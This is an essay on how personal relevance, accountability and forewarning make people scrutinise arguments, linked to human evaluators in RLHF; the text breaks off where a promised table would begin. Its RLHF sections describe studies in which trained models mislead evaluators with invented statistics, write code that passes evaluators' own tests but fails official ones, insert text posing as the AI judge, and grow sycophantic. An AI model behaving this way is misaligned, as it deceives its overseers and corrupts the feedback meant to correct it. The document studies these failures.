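# Personal Relevance, Accountability and Forewarning as Ways to Make People Examine Arguments Carefully

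## Why careful evaluation of arguments depends on motivation

Personal relevance, accountability and forewarning can lead people to examine an argument more closely. Social psychologists have studied these conditions for decades in research on persuasion, often by giving students a message and varying their reason to read it carefully. The subject now also matters for artificial intelligence, because companies train AI systems partly on people's judgments of which answers are good, and a person who judges carelessly can reward an answer that only sounds right.

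Personal relevance means that an issue bears on the reader's own life. A tenant will read every line of a proposal to raise the rent in her own building but skim the same proposal for a building across town. Accountability means expecting that one may have to justify a judgment to someone else, as when a member of a hiring panel knows that the head of department will ask her to explain her ranking. Forewarning means telling people, before they receive a message, that it is meant to persuade them or what position it will take. A friend who mentions that the free hotel breakfast comes with a sales pitch for holiday flats has given a forewarning. All three can be called "motivators".

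### The elaboration likelihood model

The best-known account of why such conditions matter is the elaboration likelihood model, which Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out as seven postulates in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*. It starts from the claim that people want to hold opinions that are correct by their own standards, since many opinions can't be checked objectively, but cannot work hard on all of them. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a proposed tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults tax attorneys and recalculates his own return under the new rules. Another supports the plan because he trusts the Treasury Secretary, or rejects it because he rejects every tax increase. People receive so many messages in a day that the response requiring less effort is often reasonable.

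The diligent citizen is engaging in elaboration, which means thinking carefully about the arguments in a message and relating them to what one already knows. Elaboration ranges from no thought about the arguments to a thorough examination of each one, and its likelihood depends on motivation and ability. Motivation concerns what a person intends to do with a message. According to Petty and Cacioppo, the factors that affect it include the personal relevance of the topic, a forewarning of persuasive intent, and "need for cognition", a person's lasting tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. Ability depends on whether the message is comprehensible, whether something distracts the reader, and how much the reader knows about the topic. Motivation cannot make up for missing ability, so a reader who wants to check an argument but can't will fall back on shortcuts, much as an indifferent reader does.

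Mental shortcuts rely on peripheral cues, such as the source's expertise or the number of arguments, which can win agreement without any scrutiny of the arguments themselves. Petty and Cacioppo compare two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, and relates each question to what she remembers of the subject. The other doesn't care or doesn't know the material, so he reasons that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "c" has come up twice already. He may be thinking hard, but about exams in general rather than the question in front of him. People can therefore put in effort without elaboration, which requires scrutinizing the arguments themselves. An evaluator who spends ten minutes on an answer's tone and layout is doing much the same thing as the unprepared student.

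The model's central prediction is that cues influence people's opinions more, and arguments less, as people become less motivated or less able to scrutinise the arguments. Researchers usually detect this change by comparing how people respond to strong and weak arguments. Petty and Cacioppo also expect opinions based on elaboration to last longer, resist later attack better and predict behaviour better than opinions based on cues.

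Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, proposed a related theory, the heuristic-systematic model. In this model, readers either work through a message's arguments or apply a simple rule such as "experts can usually be believed", which takes less effort but is less reliable. Chaiken expected readers to work through the arguments when being right matters more to them than saving effort, for instance when the topic is important to them personally or when they expect to discuss or defend their opinion.

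How hard people think is separate from whether their thinking is biased. A couple buying their first home want the best mortgage and don't mind which bank offers it, so their hard thinking will probably be fairly even-handed. Parents trying to decide whether their children are delinquents may think just as hard, but one possible conclusion threatens them, so their thoughts will tend to favour the other. Petty and Cacioppo describe the couple's thinking as relatively objective and the parents' as relatively biased, though they allow that pure cases of either are rare. Making people think more therefore may not improve their judgment. An evaluator who looks only for faults, for example, is thinking hard but will reject sound answers along with unsound ones.

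Petty and Cacioppo say themselves that objective thinking doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. They count as an argument any information that a person takes to bear on the merits of the case, whether or not it is sound. In their example of a cigarette advertisement, a picture of riders in the mountains can be an argument to teenage smokers, who may smoke partly for the image, but only a cue to an older non-smoker. Someone who reads a well-made false argument closely can still accept it if they lack the knowledge or the time to find what is wrong with it, and AI systems are now very good at producing well-made arguments.

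### How human judgments train an AI system

Developers commonly put conversational AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that turns people's judgments into a score for the system to raise. It begins with a language model that can already answer questions. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator, meaning a person who rates, compares or checks AI outputs, picks the better one or gives each a grade. The developer then trains another model, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual version the reward model assigns each answer a score *r*, fitted so that

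probability that evaluators prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Evaluators should be equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and should prefer an answer that scores one point higher about 73% of the time. Last, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model. The reward model scores these answers in place of people because having people read every answer would cost too much. In some pipelines, an AI judge replaces the human evaluators entirely.

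Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether an evaluator with limited time approves of it, and what score the reward model gives it. Training raises the score, but improves correctness only to the extent that the score tracks it. Because the reward model learned from evaluators' choices, it also learned to reward whatever misled them.

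Training on evaluators' judgments can also amplify their mistakes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of this training mathematically. The training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In an invented example, an untrained model gives two answers equally often, one wrong but persuasive and the other right but plain, and evaluators pick the persuasive one 60% of the time. Its score is then higher by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. The trained model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time at β = 1, about 88% at β = 5 and about 98% at β = 10.

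In practice, the effect shrinks where the untrained model almost always gives the same answer anyway, and it reverses where evaluators reward the truth. Shapira and colleagues looked for it in sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a wrong suggestion, generated 64 answers that agreed with the error and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then had a model produce many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the error became more common on those prompts and less common on the others. So human feedback favoured correction more often than not, but exceptions were common. The researchers ran no new study of evaluators, and their explanation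 of why people would lean towards agreement is conjecture.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that evaluators often have no settled opinion when they answer and form one on the spot from cues in the context. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency can have causes other than low effort, since a person can think hard about a question of values and still answer differently on another day.

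### What happens when evaluators meet persuasive wrong answers

Wen and colleagues made an early attempt to measure the effect on real people. They trained two small language models of the time, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs, then asked people to judge answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the reading task, they hired 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. These readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the passage in front of them. For the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. Participants earned more for correct judgments ($3 instead of $1.50 on the reading task).

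The evaluators did not supply the training signal. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used reward models trained on earlier human judgments, either of answers to this kind of question or of chatbot answers in general. For programming, they used an automatic stand-in for human judgment that checked whether a program passed the two simplest tests, after a pilot study in which people mostly wrote simple tests. Approval increased in all three set-ups, but correctness barely improved.

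| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

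After training, the reading model defended wrong answers with invented statistics and consistent arguments, whereas the untrained model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that failed the official tests but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Laziness doesn't explain the rise in errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the model was trained. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. In the terms of the elaboration likelihood model, they seem to have lacked ability more than motivation. They had a financial incentive to answer correctly, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is more than most people can read in three minutes, however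 motivated they are.

The study's explanation of where the misleading answers came from is less well supported. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant portion of the findings. On the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, so it could not reward correctness. The model in training received a passage cut so short that, in more than 85% of cases, the remaining text didn't settle the question. When the critics supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and revised the prompts, accuracy rose above 70% during training and the misleading pattern disappeared. The pattern was also absent when they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, so the missing text alone cannot explain it. They reran only one of the three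 set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people with no time to check a long article.

Both sides can be partly right. The human results remain decent evidence of how badly people judge a system that has learned to argue instead of read, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training produces one.

Newer work suggests that training on approval can do so even when the judge sees the full text. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google Gemini model on mathematics problems, using only the approval of a weaker Gemini model as the reward. The judge saw the whole problem and written solution, yet approval kept rising while accuracy fell. The model began inserting comments written as if by the judge, and the judge's written assessments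 shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Asking the judge to compare two solutions side by side made things worse. Verdicts stayed reliable for much longer when the researchers added a critic and rewarded it for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, although without a word limit the critic soon learned to win by writing at greater length. Because the judge was an AI, the experiment shows how this training affects a fallible judge but leaves open how a person would have fared.

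Other studies find that approval or persuasiveness rises as honesty declines. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers rated perfect to more than 80%, and on a set of political questions it also made weasel words and empty rhetoric more common. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and found that the training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. However, those participants were an audience for political messages, and nobody had asked them to check the claims.

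The closest recent study of people trying to get answers right is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions in areas such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. Those who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to follow a consistently wrong assistant only 21% of the time, compared with 67% for a consistently right one. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time, and they showed no sign of trusting the right one more. Evaluators also lack this feedback when they judge answers that nobody has checked. Participants who scored high on need for cognition resisted persuasion best, as the elaboration likelihood model would predict. But need for cognition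 is a lasting trait, so this correlation doesn't show whether people who score low on it would resist better if given a reason to think.

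## How to measure whether people examine arguments more closely

The standard test of whether a motivator made people think harder measures agreement with both a good case and a bad one. Careful reading should make people agree more with the good case and less with the bad one, so a change in agreement means little unless the researcher knows which case people read. Asking people is of little use, because most will say they read carefully. Timing them isn't much better, because they may not spend the time on the arguments.

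### The gap between strong and weak arguments

The researcher writes two messages for the same conclusion, one with strong arguments and one with weak ones. Half the participants receive a motivator, such as personal relevance, and half don't. Within each half, some people read the strong message and others read the weak one. Everyone then reports how much they agree with the conclusion. If the motivator increased scrutiny, the gap in agreement between the two messages should be wider among the people who received the motivator.

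Many experiments use the same arguments for requiring students to pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they can graduate. One strong argument is that, in a five-year study, grades at Duke University rose by 31% after it introduced such an exam, compared with 8% at comparable universities without one. One weak argument is that a friend of the author had to take the exam and now has a prestigious academic job.

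Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, used these materials to test personal relevance. They took their strong arguments from a pool that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in a pretest, and their weak ones from a pool that had mostly prompted counterarguments. Both messages had eight arguments, were the same length, and did not differ in pretest ratings of how hard they were to follow. In the experiment, participants rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 out of 11 and the weak ones at 4.5.

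Matching strong and weak messages in length matters because length can be a peripheral cue. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to Attitude Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, suggest that people learn from experience that strong messages tend to be longer, so they treat length as a sign of strength. An earlier experiment by Chaiken compared messages with two and six arguments. Petty and colleagues objected that a listener could notice the number of arguments without thinking about any of them. A difference in quality is much harder to notice without considering what the arguments say.

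*Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) gives an example of a widening gap. In one experiment, 174 students read an educator's case for the comprehensive exam, which included a letter with six fairly long arguments, either strong or weak. Some students learned that their university could introduce the exam the following year, and others that it could not for ten years. The students rated their agreement on a scale from −4 to +4.

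| When the exam could start | Weak letter | Strong letter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| In ten years | 1.51 | 1.59 | 0.08 |
| Next year | 0.33 | 1.94 | 1.61 |

Students with nothing at stake agreed about equally with both letters. Among those who might have to sit the exam, the weak letter lost most of its support, while agreement with the strong letter barely changed. If the researchers had used only the weak letter, they might have concluded that personal relevance makes people resist persuasion. With only the strong letter, they would have seen hardly any change. And if the prospect of an exam had just made students feel negative about the whole idea, agreement with both letters should have fallen by a similar amount, leaving the gap between them unchanged.

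### Listing thoughts and recalling arguments

The gap shows that argument quality affected people's opinions, but it shows little about what they were thinking. To find out, researchers use thought listing. Participants typically get about three minutes to write down their thoughts about the message. They or independent judges then mark each thought as favourable, unfavourable or neutral, and the researcher subtracts the number of unfavourable thoughts from the number of favourable ones. Psychologists also apply thought listing to clinical problems, as Cacioppo (1997) describes in *Mapping Cognitive Structures and Processes Through Verbal Content*.

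Sorting the thoughts by subject also helps to show whether students examined the arguments. A student who writes that the author seems well qualified has had a favourable thought without examining any argument, whereas one who doubts that an exam would raise graduates' salaries has examined one. Kruglanski and Thompson's judges separated thoughts about the author, the arguments in the letter, the exam in general, and new arguments that the students had come up with themselves. They put remarks such as a complaint about the heat in the room in another category. The judges agreed with one another 74% of the time on average.

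If a motivator increases fairly objective scrutiny, people should list more favourable thoughts about strong arguments and more unfavourable thoughts about weak ones. If it produces more unfavourable thoughts about both, it has probably made people hostile instead. However, people who have just stated an opinion may list thoughts that justify it, whether or not they had those thoughts while reading. This could have happened in Kruglanski and Thompson's experiments, because they collected the lists after the opinions. Asking for thoughts first may instead prompt thinking that the message did not.

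A seemingly simpler measure is how many arguments people remember. Older theories of persuasion emphasized how well an audience learns and retains a message. Petty and colleagues gave participants four minutes to list the arguments they had heard, and two judges checked the lists for accuracy.

Remembering an argument is different from having judged it. One juror may decide on the spot that an alibi is impossible, and a week later remember only that the witness was lying. Another may be able to repeat the alibi in detail without ever having wondered whether it was true. People may also remember an argument because it was so bad. A recall test can identify readers who took in nothing, but it can't show whether an evaluator who recites everything an AI system wrote has checked any of it.

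### Whether "strong" arguments are sound

The standard test has a more basic problem. Petty and Cacioppo call a message strong if people who are told to think about it have mostly favourable thoughts, and weak if they have mostly unfavourable ones. In *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, O'Keefe calls this treatment of argument quality indefensible because it uses no independent standard of good argument. He had argued in an earlier book that if strong arguments are by definition the ones that persuade people who think, then finding that they do so is like finding that bachelors are unmarried. And if an experiment found no such effect, the researchers could always say that their materials were faulty.

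I think the objection has to be split in two, because it hits one use of the test much harder than the other.

Choosing arguments by pretest undermines the claim that sound arguments win when people think, but it does less damage to the test as a measure of scrutiny. The pretest identifies arguments that lose support when people are told to think about them. Researchers then give those arguments to different people, without that instruction, and check whether a motivator has the same effect. The motivator could easily have turned out not to have that effect.

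The strong arguments are also better arguments, as O'Keefe himself says. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak'* (2002) reports a systematic check. Two judges, one of them a lecturer in argumentation, classified the reasoning in 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments and answered a set of critical questions for each type of reasoning. For an explanation, for instance, they asked whether another explanation was plausible. About 90% of the answers for the strong arguments were favourable and 3% unfavourable, compared with 71% and 25% for the weak arguments. There were only two judges, but they assessed quality by criteria that did not depend on what persuades people.

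It remains unclear which differences readers notice. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, point out that the materials mix up how likely a claimed consequence is with how desirable it is. Their participants saw a difference only in desirability. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, a 2020 analysis of weak arguments used in studies, found that some described consequences that were irrelevant to the participants. Others described unwelcome consequences, which made them arguments for the other side. One of the weak exam arguments, for example, is that the exam would make students more anxious, which readers can find unconvincing without reading very closely.

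After the 2002 check, the same researchers tested logical flaws separately. They gave 60 Dutch students three arguments for an oral final exam. The strong and weak versions promised the same benefits and differed only in the support for them. In one weak argument, grades had risen after a university introduced the exam, but the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period. The flaws made no detectable difference to agreement, even among students who had been led to expect the exam at their own university the next year. With 15 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The small sample does not so easily explain why only 2 of the 302 thoughts the students listed mentioned any of the flaws, although the researchers had used pilot tests to check whether readers could see them.

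People do seem able to use standards of logic. When Schellens, Šorm and colleagues showed laypeople a strong and a weak argument and asked why one was better, they used general criteria from informal logic. But the researchers had asked them to compare arguments, which the Dutch students were not asked to do. Personal relevance may give someone a reason to think about an exam without prompting them to ask what else could have raised the grades.

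When an AI system gives a wrong answer with fluent, plausible support, that answer may well count as a strong argument by Petty and Cacioppo's definition, because people who think about it have mostly favourable thoughts. A motivator could then pass the standard test and still make evaluators more likely to accept the wrong answer.

### Whether cues and arguments differ in kind

Kruglanski and Thompson object to the theory behind the test because they see cues and arguments as two forms of evidence. Suppose an environmental specialist says governments should ban freon in household appliances because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener believes anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and concludes that freon should be. Another believes experts are usually right, and reaches the same conclusion because the speaker is an expert. Both listeners draw their conclusion from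 a general belief and a particular fact, so Kruglanski and Thompson see no reason to say that different processes persuaded them.

They argue that cues and arguments looked different in earlier experiments because the cues were easier to process. In 13 prominent studies, the cue came before the arguments or alongside them, and it was usually much shorter. An unmotivated reader would take in the short, early item and skim the rest, whatever each contained.

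To test this, the researchers replaced the usual brief description of a source with a one-page CV. It presented the educator who supported the exam as either a specialist in university curricula or someone who worked on physical education for elementary school pupils. All students then read the same letter. Expertise raised agreement from −0.95 to 0.22 among students whose own university might adopt the exam, and made no reliable difference among the others. This is the reverse of the usual finding, in which expertise matters most to people with little at stake. In a further experiment, having to remember a nine-digit number removed the expert's advantage when the description was a long CV, but not when it was two sentences.

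Before the letter, the 174 students had read two one-sentence arguments, which were also either strong or weak. Compared with weak ones, strong opening arguments raised agreement from 0.93 to 2.20 when the exam was ten years away, but only from 1.12 to 1.32 when it was close. So short, early arguments had the same pattern of effects that cues usually have.

Defenders of the elaboration likelihood model could reply that Petty and Cacioppo already allow the same fact to serve as a cue in one situation and an argument in another, and never said that cues had to be simple. A long CV might also have affected how students read the letter, which mixed strong and weak arguments. Kruglanski and Thompson checked for this in the thoughts students listed. With the long CV, expertise had its effect through students' thoughts about the exam in general and their own new arguments, rather than through their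 thoughts about the arguments in the letter. Kruglanski and Thompson's article drew 15 published commentaries, including one from Petty and colleagues, and Kruglanski and Thompson answered the commentaries in *The illusory second mode, or the cue is the message* (1999).

The strong–weak test can work whether or not people who read more carefully pay less attention to cues, as long as the two messages match in length, difficulty and position. But it seems unsafe to assume that they will pay less attention. A motivated evaluator may study an answer's long list of references and be more impressed by it. To test whether a motivator reduces the influence of such features, researchers have to vary them separately from the quality of the answer.

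### From strong and weak arguments to right and wrong answers

For AI feedback, researchers need to compare how evaluators judge right and wrong answers. This requires questions whose correct answers the researchers already know, and wrong answers persuasive enough to fool people. They can then record H, the share of right answers that evaluators accept, and F, the share of wrong answers that they accept. The first section's figures from the experiments by Wen and colleagues, on how many wrong answers people approved, are values of F. A fall in F alone doesn't show that evaluators have improved, because they can also lower F by rejecting more answers of both kinds.

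Signal detection theory, a standard method in the psychology of perception, separates the two possibilities. It treats each answer as giving the evaluator an impression of how sound it is. Right answers give a better impression on average, but the two sets overlap, and the evaluator accepts any answer whose impression exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

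d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means that the evaluator can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The evaluator leans towards accepting answers if c is negative and towards rejecting them if c is positive. The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong answers both follow normal curves with the same spread, which is only roughly true in practice.

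In an invented example, evaluators without any motivator accept 85% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. Since z(0.85) is 1.036 and z(0.45) is −0.126, d′ is about 1.16 and c about −0.46. These evaluators can partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but they accept answers too readily. The researchers then try two motivators.

| Condition | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | d′ | c |
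|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 85% | 45% | 1.16 | −0.46 |
| Motivator A | 86% | 25% | 1.75 | −0.20 |
| Motivator B | 70% | 25% | 1.20 | 0.08 |

With either motivator, evaluators reject 20 more wrong answers per hundred. Under A, they accept about as many right answers as before (one more per hundred), so they have become more discerning. Under B, they also reject 15 more right answers per hundred, and d′ hardly changes. They have mostly become stricter, and the developer could probably have gotten a similar result by telling them to reject an answer whenever they were in doubt.

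The difference between H and F, the nearest equivalent of the strong–weak gap, would be a little misleading here, because it rises from 40 points to 45 under B even though sensitivity is almost unchanged. The percentage of correct verdicts is more misleading, because it depends on what share of the answers are right. If half are right, B raises it from 70% to 72.5%. If 80% are right, B lowers it from 79% to 71%. A raises it in both cases, to 80.5% and about 84%.

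Many evaluators choose between two answers instead of accepting or rejecting one. When exactly one of the two is right, being stricter overall can't help them, because they have to pick one. If they don't favour the first or second position, d′ is √2 times z of the share of correct choices. In the example, evaluators would pick the right answer about 79% of the time at baseline, about 89% under motivator A, and about 80% under motivator B.

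## Making an issue personally relevant

Researchers usually make an issue relevant by changing where or when a proposal would take effect. For example, students all hear the same speaker give the same arguments for a new exam. Some learn that their own university may introduce it next year, while others learn that a distant university is considering it, or that nothing will change for ten years, by which time they will have graduated. Only a sentence or two differs between the versions.

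Older methods were worse at isolating the effect of personal relevance. Some researchers compared people who already cared about an issue with people who didn't, and others gave one group an important topic and another group a trivial one. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983) point out in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* that people who care about an issue may also know more about it and hold more extreme opinions, so any of these could explain a difference between the groups. They credit the better method to Apsler and Sears (1968). In *Warning, personal involvement, and attitude change*, Apsler and Sears told some students that a change in university regulations would take effect while they were still enrolled, and others that it would take effect after they had left.

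*Effects of Involvement on Persuasion* (Johnson and Eagly, 1989) reviews two experiments from 1979 in which Petty and Cacioppo took up this method. One concerned the hours at which students could have visitors of the other sex in their dormitories. A speaker proposed changing these hours either at the students' own university or at a college few of them knew. Half the students heard a proposal they already favoured, and half heard one they opposed. Personal relevance made the proposal students favoured more persuasive and the one they opposed less persuasive.

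That result could mean that the students with something at stake examined the case more closely, or just that they defended their existing opinion more strongly. Petty and Cacioppo's other experiment distinguished between these explanations. Every student heard a proposal for the comprehensive exam, which students generally opposed, but some heard strong arguments for it and others weak ones. Relevance raised agreement with the strong arguments and lowered agreement with the weak ones, and the students' favourable and unfavourable thoughts showed the same pattern. Students who were only defending their opposition to exams should have resisted both messages.

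### The chancellor's exam

The 1979 experiments left open whether relevance also makes people pay less attention to cues. Petty and colleagues tested this in 1981 with 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri. They told the students that the university was reassessing its academic policies and that the new chancellor wanted recommendations. Several people and groups had supposedly prepared taped policy statements that the campus radio station might broadcast, and the psychology department was helping by having students rate the sound quality. This cover story gave students a reason to listen while hiding the researchers' aim of changing their opinions.

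Each student sat in a separate cubicle and heard one tape over headphones. The speaker was always the same man, and he always argued for the comprehensive exam. The researchers varied three things, which made eight groups of about 18 students:

- The chancellor was planning changes either for the following year or for ten years later.
- The arguments were strong or weak.
- The tape drew on a report either by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor, or by a class at a local high school.

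Afterwards the students rated the exam on two measures, supposedly because their own views might affect their ratings of the sound. The researchers combined the answers into one score, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| Arguments | Next year, Carnegie Commission | Next year, high-school class | In ten years, Carnegie Commission | In ten years, high-school class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
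| Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.25 | −0.64 |

The gap between strong and weak arguments, averaged over the two sources, was about 1.1 when the exam was a year away and about 0.3 when it was ten years away. The pattern was reversed for the source, with the Carnegie Commission's name adding about 0.1 among students who might have to sit the exam and about 0.7 among the rest. Both differences between the groups were statistically reliable, though the one for the source only just (p < 0.05, against p < 0.02 for the arguments).

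In the table, the weak arguments are the closest thing to a bad answer from an AI system. When the exam was ten years off, the weak case attributed to the Carnegie Commission scored 0.25, almost as high as the strong case from the same source. When the exam was a year off, it scored −0.38. The same weak case attributed to the high-school class scored badly at either date. Relevance seems to have removed the credit that a respected name gave to a poor argument, but the groups were small, and this drop was not reliable on its own. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam next year differed reliably from 18 students who had heard no tape (average −0.18).

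The researchers' own checks suggest that the relevance manipulation was fairly mild. On an 11-point scale, students in the "next year" condition rated their likelihood of facing the exam at only 5.5, compared with 2.7 in the "ten years" condition. The expertise manipulation was milder still. Attributing the message to the Carnegie Commission raised ratings of the author's qualifications from 5.7 to 6.8, whereas hearing strong arguments instead of weak ones raised them from 4.9 to 7.6. Students apparently judged the author's qualifications more by his arguments than by who he was.

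Relevance had no effect on how many arguments students could remember. They recalled about four of the eight strong arguments and three of the eight weak ones, whichever date they had heard, and those who remembered more did not agree more. As far as this test could show, the students with a stake took in no more of the tape than the others did, but they had thought more about what they heard.

Petty and colleagues give two explanations for why people examine arguments more carefully when an issue is personally relevant. People are more motivated, because a correct opinion matters more when the issue will affect them, and an opinion based on the arguments is easier to defend if challenged. They are also better able to evaluate arguments, because they have usually thought more about matters that concern them and so have knowledge to test a new argument against.

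The students in both conditions of this experiment knew the same amount about the exam, so the researchers lean towards motivation as the explanation. They allow that thinking "this is about me" might also bring to mind knowledge that helps a person work out what a proposal would mean. I find the distinction between motivation and knowledge useful for AI feedback. An evaluator rating an answer about another country's tax law could come to believe that the answer matters a great deal and still lack the background that a taxpayer there has built up over the years.

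Combining ways of making people think does not necessarily make them think more. In another 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Heesacker found that rhetorical questions in a message made students with little at stake think more about the arguments, but disrupted the thinking of students with a lot at stake, who were already considering the arguments.

### Razors and trimesters

In their 1983 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann used a more ordinary stake than an exam that might stop you graduating. They gave 160 students a booklet of twelve advertisements, one of them for an invented disposable razor called Edge. Some students read that they could choose a brand of razor to take home as a thank-you gift and that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. Others read that they could choose a brand of toothpaste and that Edge was being tested only on the East Coast.

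The strong advertisement claimed, among other things, that Edge had given twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor. The weak one said that the razor floated in water "with a minimum of rust" and could be used only once "but will be memorable". The advertisement showed either two well-liked sports stars or ordinary people from Bakersfield, California.

Students rated the razor from −4 to +4. The gap in ratings between the strong and weak advertisements was 3.1 points among students who would be choosing a razor and 0.9 among those choosing toothpaste. The sports stars raised ratings by 1.1 points in the toothpaste group. In the razor group, ratings were 0.2 points lower with the stars than without them, which was not a reliable difference.

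The gap widened mostly because the weak advertisement's average rating fell from 0.5 to −1.2, while the strong one's rose only from 1.4 to 1.9. In the 1981 exam experiment, however, the strong arguments gained more than the weak ones lost. A developer who wants evaluators to catch bad answers cares most about the loss for weak arguments, and these two experiments give no firm idea of how large it will be. Participants in the razor experiment also had a tiny but real stake, since they would take a razor home. Evaluators won't, so a developer would need a substitute, such as pay or work that feels worthwhile.

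Petty and colleagues also asked students to list their thoughts about the razor. The students listed barely more than one each, and relevance did not affect the lists, perhaps because the students had to look through the whole booklet first. The evidence that the razor group thought harder therefore comes from the pattern of their ratings.

In an earlier experiment with a shampoo advertisement, good-looking endorsers helped as much with students who could soon buy the product as with those who couldn't. The researchers proposed afterwards that an endorser's hair is evidence about a shampoo. This is plausible, but it shows how easily a theory that lets one feature be either a cue or an argument can be made to fit a result it didn't predict.

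Chaiken used a similar manipulation on 80 students at the University of Toronto. They read a university administrator's case for dividing the year into three terms, and were told the change would come either soon, in 1981, or four years later, in 1985. In one version, the administrator had insulted the students and their city in an interview, and then gave five arguments. In the other, he had praised them and gave one argument. When the change was set for 1985, the version with praise and one argument moved opinion by 4.7 points on a 15-point scale, compared with 2.2 for the version with insults and five arguments. When it was set for 1981, the version with insults and five arguments did slightly better (3.7 against 2.8), but that difference could easily have been chance.

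So relevance changed how much liking the speaker influenced students relative to the five arguments. The experiment can't show whether students weighed those arguments or merely noticed that there were five. It also included no weak arguments, so it didn't test whether relevance helps people reject a bad case.

### Three ways of caring about an issue

These results were odd when they first appeared, because earlier research had concluded that people who care about an issue are harder to persuade. In the social judgment theory of Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Sherif and their colleagues, people sort the possible positions on an issue into those they accept, those they reject and those they have no strong feelings about. The more the issue matters to them, the more positions they reject, so a message from the other side is likely to argue for one they reject. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment,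 and Action* (1973) reported five studies that fit this theory. People who were more involved changed their minds less after short messages and were choosier about whom they found credible.

Johnson and Eagly argued that the two lines of research had used "involvement" to mean different things, and proposed three kinds. Outcome-relevant involvement means caring about an issue because its result will affect one's own goals, as the exam would affect a student who wants a degree. Value-relevant involvement means caring because the issue touches one's lasting values, as abortion or arms control does for many people. Impression-relevant involvement means caring about how others will see the opinion one expresses.

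The same topic can be outcome-relevant in one setting and value-relevant in another. Although a rise in tuition fees seems outcome-relevant, Johnson and Eagly classed one study of the topic, run at the University of California around 1970, as value-relevant because students had recently marched on the State Capitol over the issue.

Johnson and Eagly then combined the results of 38 studies in a meta-analysis. For each study they calculated an effect size, d, which is the average agreement of the more involved people minus that of the less involved, divided by the standard deviation. Overall, the studies suggested that involvement slightly reduces persuasion (d = −0.21). But this average hides important differences, so they analyzed the three kinds of involvement separately, and within each kind they separated strong messages from weak ones. Where the original researchers hadn't varied the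 strength of their arguments, 182 undergraduates rated it.

The last column of the table is calculated by subtraction, using Johnson and Eagly's figures. It shows the change in the gap between strong and weak arguments, which the standard test uses to measure scrutiny.

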